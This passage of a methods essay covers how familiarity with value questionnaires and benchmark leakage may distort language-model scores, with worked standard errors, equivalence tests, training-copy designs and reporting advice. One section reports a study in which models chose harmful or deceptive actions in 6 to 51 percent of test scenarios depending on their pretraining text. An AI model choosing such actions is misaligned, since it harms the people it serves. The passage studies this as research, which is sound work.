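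Even if all the assumptions hold, the design doesn't show whether 5.4 or 4.6 better describes the model. Deciding that requires evidence from outside the questionnaire, and Song and colleagues provide a little. On average, their cue-reduced items agreed better with the probabilities of replies to users than the original items did, as one would expect if questionnaire scores are distorted when it is obvious what an item measures. However, the measure based on replies also has problems.

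### Why more answers don't replace more items

The example treats each score as exact, but each one is an average over a few items. Suppose there are three familiar and three new items, and the model's average ratings of individual items vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each set. The standard error of the difference between the two sets is

SE = √(0.6²/3 + 0.6²/3) = 0.49

With thirty items in each set, it falls to 0.15. The model's drop of 0.8 would then be clear, whereas with three items in each set it could easily be due to which items the researcher happened to write.

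Asking the same items more often hardly helps. Suppose the model's answers to a single item also vary between sessions, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.64 with one answer to each of the six items and 0.49 with 100 answers to each, and a million answers wouldn't lower it further. Repetition makes the average for these six items more precise but doesn't show how the model would answer others.

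In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, for example, Ziaei (2026) fine-tuned models on 15 WVS questions and tested them on six others, using 10,000 answers from people in twelve countries. The best model predicted 57.9 percent of the answers correctly. If the 10,000 predictions were independent, the 95 percent interval would extend about one point either way. Ziaei instead resampled the 71 combinations of country and question, which gave an interval from 52.0 to 63.8, about six times as wide. Even this may be too narrow for a claim about WVS questions in general, because the 71 combinations cover only six questions.

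Human answers can reduce the error as well as correct for meaning. Some items are easier for everyone to agree with, so the researcher should subtract people's average rating of each item from the model's. If the two sets of ratings vary equally and correlate at 0.9, the standard deviation of the differences is 0.27 instead of 0.6, and the standard error with three items in each set falls from 0.49 to 0.22. A correlation of 0.5 leaves the error unchanged, and a lower one increases it.

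The 40-item PVQ has only about four items per value, so a researcher can't get thirty familiar items for a single value. The researcher can write more new items, but the small number of familiar ones will still limit the precision of the comparison. To test the effect of familiarity in general, the researcher can combine all ten values after predicting whether familiarity should raise or lower each score. Without these predictions, a rise in benevolence and a fall in power would cancel out.

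The comparison with paraphrases is more precise because each paraphrase can be paired with its original. Suppose the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 0.3. With four pairs, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.15, which is too large to detect an effect of 0.1. With all 40 pairs, it falls to about 0.05, which is just small enough.

### Showing that a difference is small

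Researchers often find no significant difference between two versions and conclude that contamination isn't a problem. With few items, this conclusion is unjustified because the test can miss a large effect. If the standard error of the corrected difference in the example is 0.49, its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.9. (The interval extends more than two standard errors either way because a standard error estimated from six items is itself uncertain.) The difference isn't significant, but the data are compatible with an effect of almost two points on a five-point scale.

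An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. The researcher first sets a margin, such as 0.3 points in either direction. One test checks whether the true difference is below 0.3, and another whether it is above −0.3. If both results are significant at the 5 percent level, the two versions count as equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3.

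The table shows three possible results with thirty items in each set and a standard error of 0.15.

| Corrected difference | 95 percent interval | 90 percent interval | Conclusion with a margin of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.24 to 0.76 | The answers differ |
| 0.15 | −0.16 to 0.46 | −0.11 to 0.41 | Undecided |
| 0.02 | −0.29 to 0.33 | −0.24 to 0.28 | Equivalent within the margin |

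A conventional test would treat 0.15 and 0.02 alike, as not significant. The equivalence test separates them.

Establishing equivalence takes many items. With three in each set, the 90 percent interval extends about a point on either side of the observed difference, so the test would fail even if that difference were zero. With thirty in each set and no true difference, the test would pass only about one time in five. An 80 percent chance of passing requires about 70 items in each set, or human ratings that closely follow the model's.

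The margin should depend on what the researcher wants to claim. If a paper reports that a model values benevolence more than universalism, and the two scores are 0.4 apart, a shift of 0.4 in one of them could erase the finding, so the margin must be smaller than 0.4. The researcher must also set it before seeing the answers, since afterwards it is easy to pick a margin just wide enough to pass. Registering the margin with a date, as Bafna and colleagues did with their thresholds, lets readers verify that it was set beforehand.

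### Training copies with and without the questionnaire

All these comparisons use models whose training the researcher didn't control, so an unnoticed difference between the items can always be mistaken for an effect of familiarity. A more direct test is to control the exposure by training several copies of one model on different texts and comparing their answers.

| Additional training text | What a difference from the control copy would show |
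|---|---|
| Unrelated text of the same length (control) | |
| The items alone | An effect of having seen the wording |
| The items with their scoring key | A further effect of knowing what each item measures |
| Articles describing typical answers | An effect of learned expectations about respondents |

Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, did something similar with two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. They chose 600 questions that a model had answered incorrectly and whose text the model predicted relatively poorly, to reduce the chance that it had already seen them. They trained the model on 300 of these for ten passes and held back the other 300. They repeated this for four models on both tests. Because they knew which questions had leaked, they could measure how well different methods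 detected the leak.

Hidayat and colleagues wanted to compare detection methods rather than measure how much the leak changed the scores. Their procedure could also be used with value questionnaires, but the researcher would have to select items solely for their unpredictable text. They also found that models often answered leaked questions incorrectly, and suggest this is because learning to continue a text is different from learning to choose among options. The same may be true of questionnaires.

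*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect on scores directly. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with a meaningless code name and four possible values, one of them correct. Nothing in the task reveals the correct value, so a model without the leaked information can only guess. Singh trained two copies of each model, one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, then tested both copies on every task.

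Each task therefore serves as its own control. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on database tasks was 25.0 percent without exposure and 35.7 percent with it. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models and two programming languages. Singh calculated the uncertainty from the number of tasks rather than from the 589,824 answers.

When Singh paraphrased the tasks, the effect averaged 6.28 points, almost as large as the 6.33 for the original wording. If value items behaved similarly, memory could lead a model to give the same answers to familiar items and their paraphrases. The 0.1 for exact wording in the invented example would then understate the effect of memory. But Singh's paraphrases kept the code name, which was enough to look up the answer. A paraphrased portrait has no such label, so memory of the original may affect the model's answer less.

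### Adapting the test to values

To adapt Singh's method, a researcher could write 60 new portraits, validate them on people and split them at random into two sets of 30. The researcher would train one copy of a model on web pages containing the first set and another copy on pages containing the second, then have both copies rate all 60. For each portrait, subtracting the unexposed copy's rating from the exposed copy's gives the effect of exposure. Both ratings are of the same portrait, so they need no correction for differences in meaning. Validation on people is still necessary to establish what the portraits measure.

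Exposure might raise some ratings and lower others, so the researcher should also look at the size of the changes regardless of direction. Two copies of a model trained on the same text in different random orders will also disagree somewhat, and the effect of exposure has to exceed this disagreement. Singh trained only one copy for each half of the tasks, so his intervals don't include this source of error. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes a stronger design with five pairs of training runs. Both runs in a pair have the same starting point and the same background text in the same order, and they differ only in whether the text includes test questions.

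Using unpublished portraits also avoids the problem that most models have probably already seen the PVQ. Extra training on the PVQ would therefore show only the effect of additional exposure. If the answers didn't change, that might be because the earlier exposure had already had its full effect. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* limits its claims to additional exposure for this reason.

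For typical answers, the researcher could invent the published averages. Take the portrait "She likes colleagues to check with her before they decide anything." The researcher would train one copy of the model on articles reporting that people rate it 2 on average, and another on articles reporting that they rate it 5. If each copy's own rating moved toward the figure in its articles, the models would be using published averages when they answer. The researcher should assign the high and low figures at random, in case the groups of items differ to begin with. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) suggests that this happened in its experiment on leaked test answers, where the effect remained detectable after much further training for the most and the least repeated questions but not for those in between.

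After training, the researcher should run a recall test on every copy. If an exposed copy can't reproduce the portraits, unchanged ratings may only mean that it hasn't memorized them. If it can reproduce them and an equivalence test shows that its ratings are unchanged, it has memorized the questionnaire but its answers don't depend on that memorization.

### The nearest existing experiments

No one appears to have published a study that trains copies of a model with and without a values or personality questionnaire and compares their answers. In the closest experiment on learned expectations, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the training text about AI systems. For one model, they added millions of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, about 1 percent of the total text. They then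 gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful or deceptive. They also gave them a personality test, but the texts they varied were about AI behavior, not the test.

| Share of harmful choices | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training text | 45% | 40% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| With documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |

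The documents about well-behaved AI changed the choices almost equally in both kinds of scenario. A researcher who had only the model trained on these documents would see 9 percent on the covered scenarios and 6 percent on the others, and might conclude that the documents had little effect, although they had lowered both figures by more than 30 points. Descriptions of how chatbots answer value questionnaires could also shift a model's answers to both familiar and new items. Even a successful equivalence test between the two sets of items wouldn't detect this shift, so researchers would need to compare the model with a copy not trained on those descriptions.

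Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, wrote 594 statements about Schwartz's ten values and recorded how each of three open models rated them from 1 to 6. They then trained a copy of each model to give the lowest rating to every statement about one value and the model's usual ratings to the rest. They trained a control copy on the same statements with the usual ratings for all of them, so the training data differed only in the ratings for the chosen value.

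The copies' ratings of statements held back from training also changed. Their judgments of conflicts described on Reddit changed for most of the values tested, but not for conformity. A model can therefore extend the ratings it has learned to new statements. However, Nie and colleagues trained the copies on completed ratings, which a web page with a questionnaire and its key does not contain. Their result shows what could happen if a model learned from completed questionnaires, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of items without ratings.

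These experiments also differ in cost. Singh and Hidayat and colleagues trained small add-ons to existing models, which most university groups could afford. Each of the main training runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on high-end processors. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), a study of leaked translation tests, cut its training budget by 53.6 percent by starting the contaminated and clean runs from the same partly trained model.

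The method that needs less compute is less realistic, because it repeats a few texts many times at the end of training. Singh repeated each record 32 times, while a real questionnaire is a tiny part of the pretraining text and instruction tuning comes afterwards. A researcher could make the test more realistic by adding the questionnaire to an open base model's training text at several levels of repetition and then giving every copy the same instruction tuning. The effects of pretraining text can persist after instruction tuning. After identical further training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, a model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

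### What a report should state

Few researchers who give a value questionnaire to a model can run all these tests. But any of them can report enough for readers to judge how much familiarity might matter:

- The source of the items, including the questionnaire's version and language and the date it was first published. A translation needs the date of the original as well, because a model may know the items in that language, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė acknowledge.
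- The exact version of the model and its training cutoff, or a statement that the developer hasn't disclosed one. If the study compares answers with survey results, it should also give the date on which those results became public.
- The results of a recall test, with the share of refusals and the score that a plausible guess would get. Han and colleagues provide such baselines for four questionnaires.
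- Every version of every item, including discarded ones but not those withheld for future tests, with the model's average answer to each.
- The human data, including how many people answered each version, how the researchers recruited them, how many already knew the questionnaire, and the average answer to each item.
- The prompt, the number of sessions per item, and the equivalence margin with the date on which the researchers set it.
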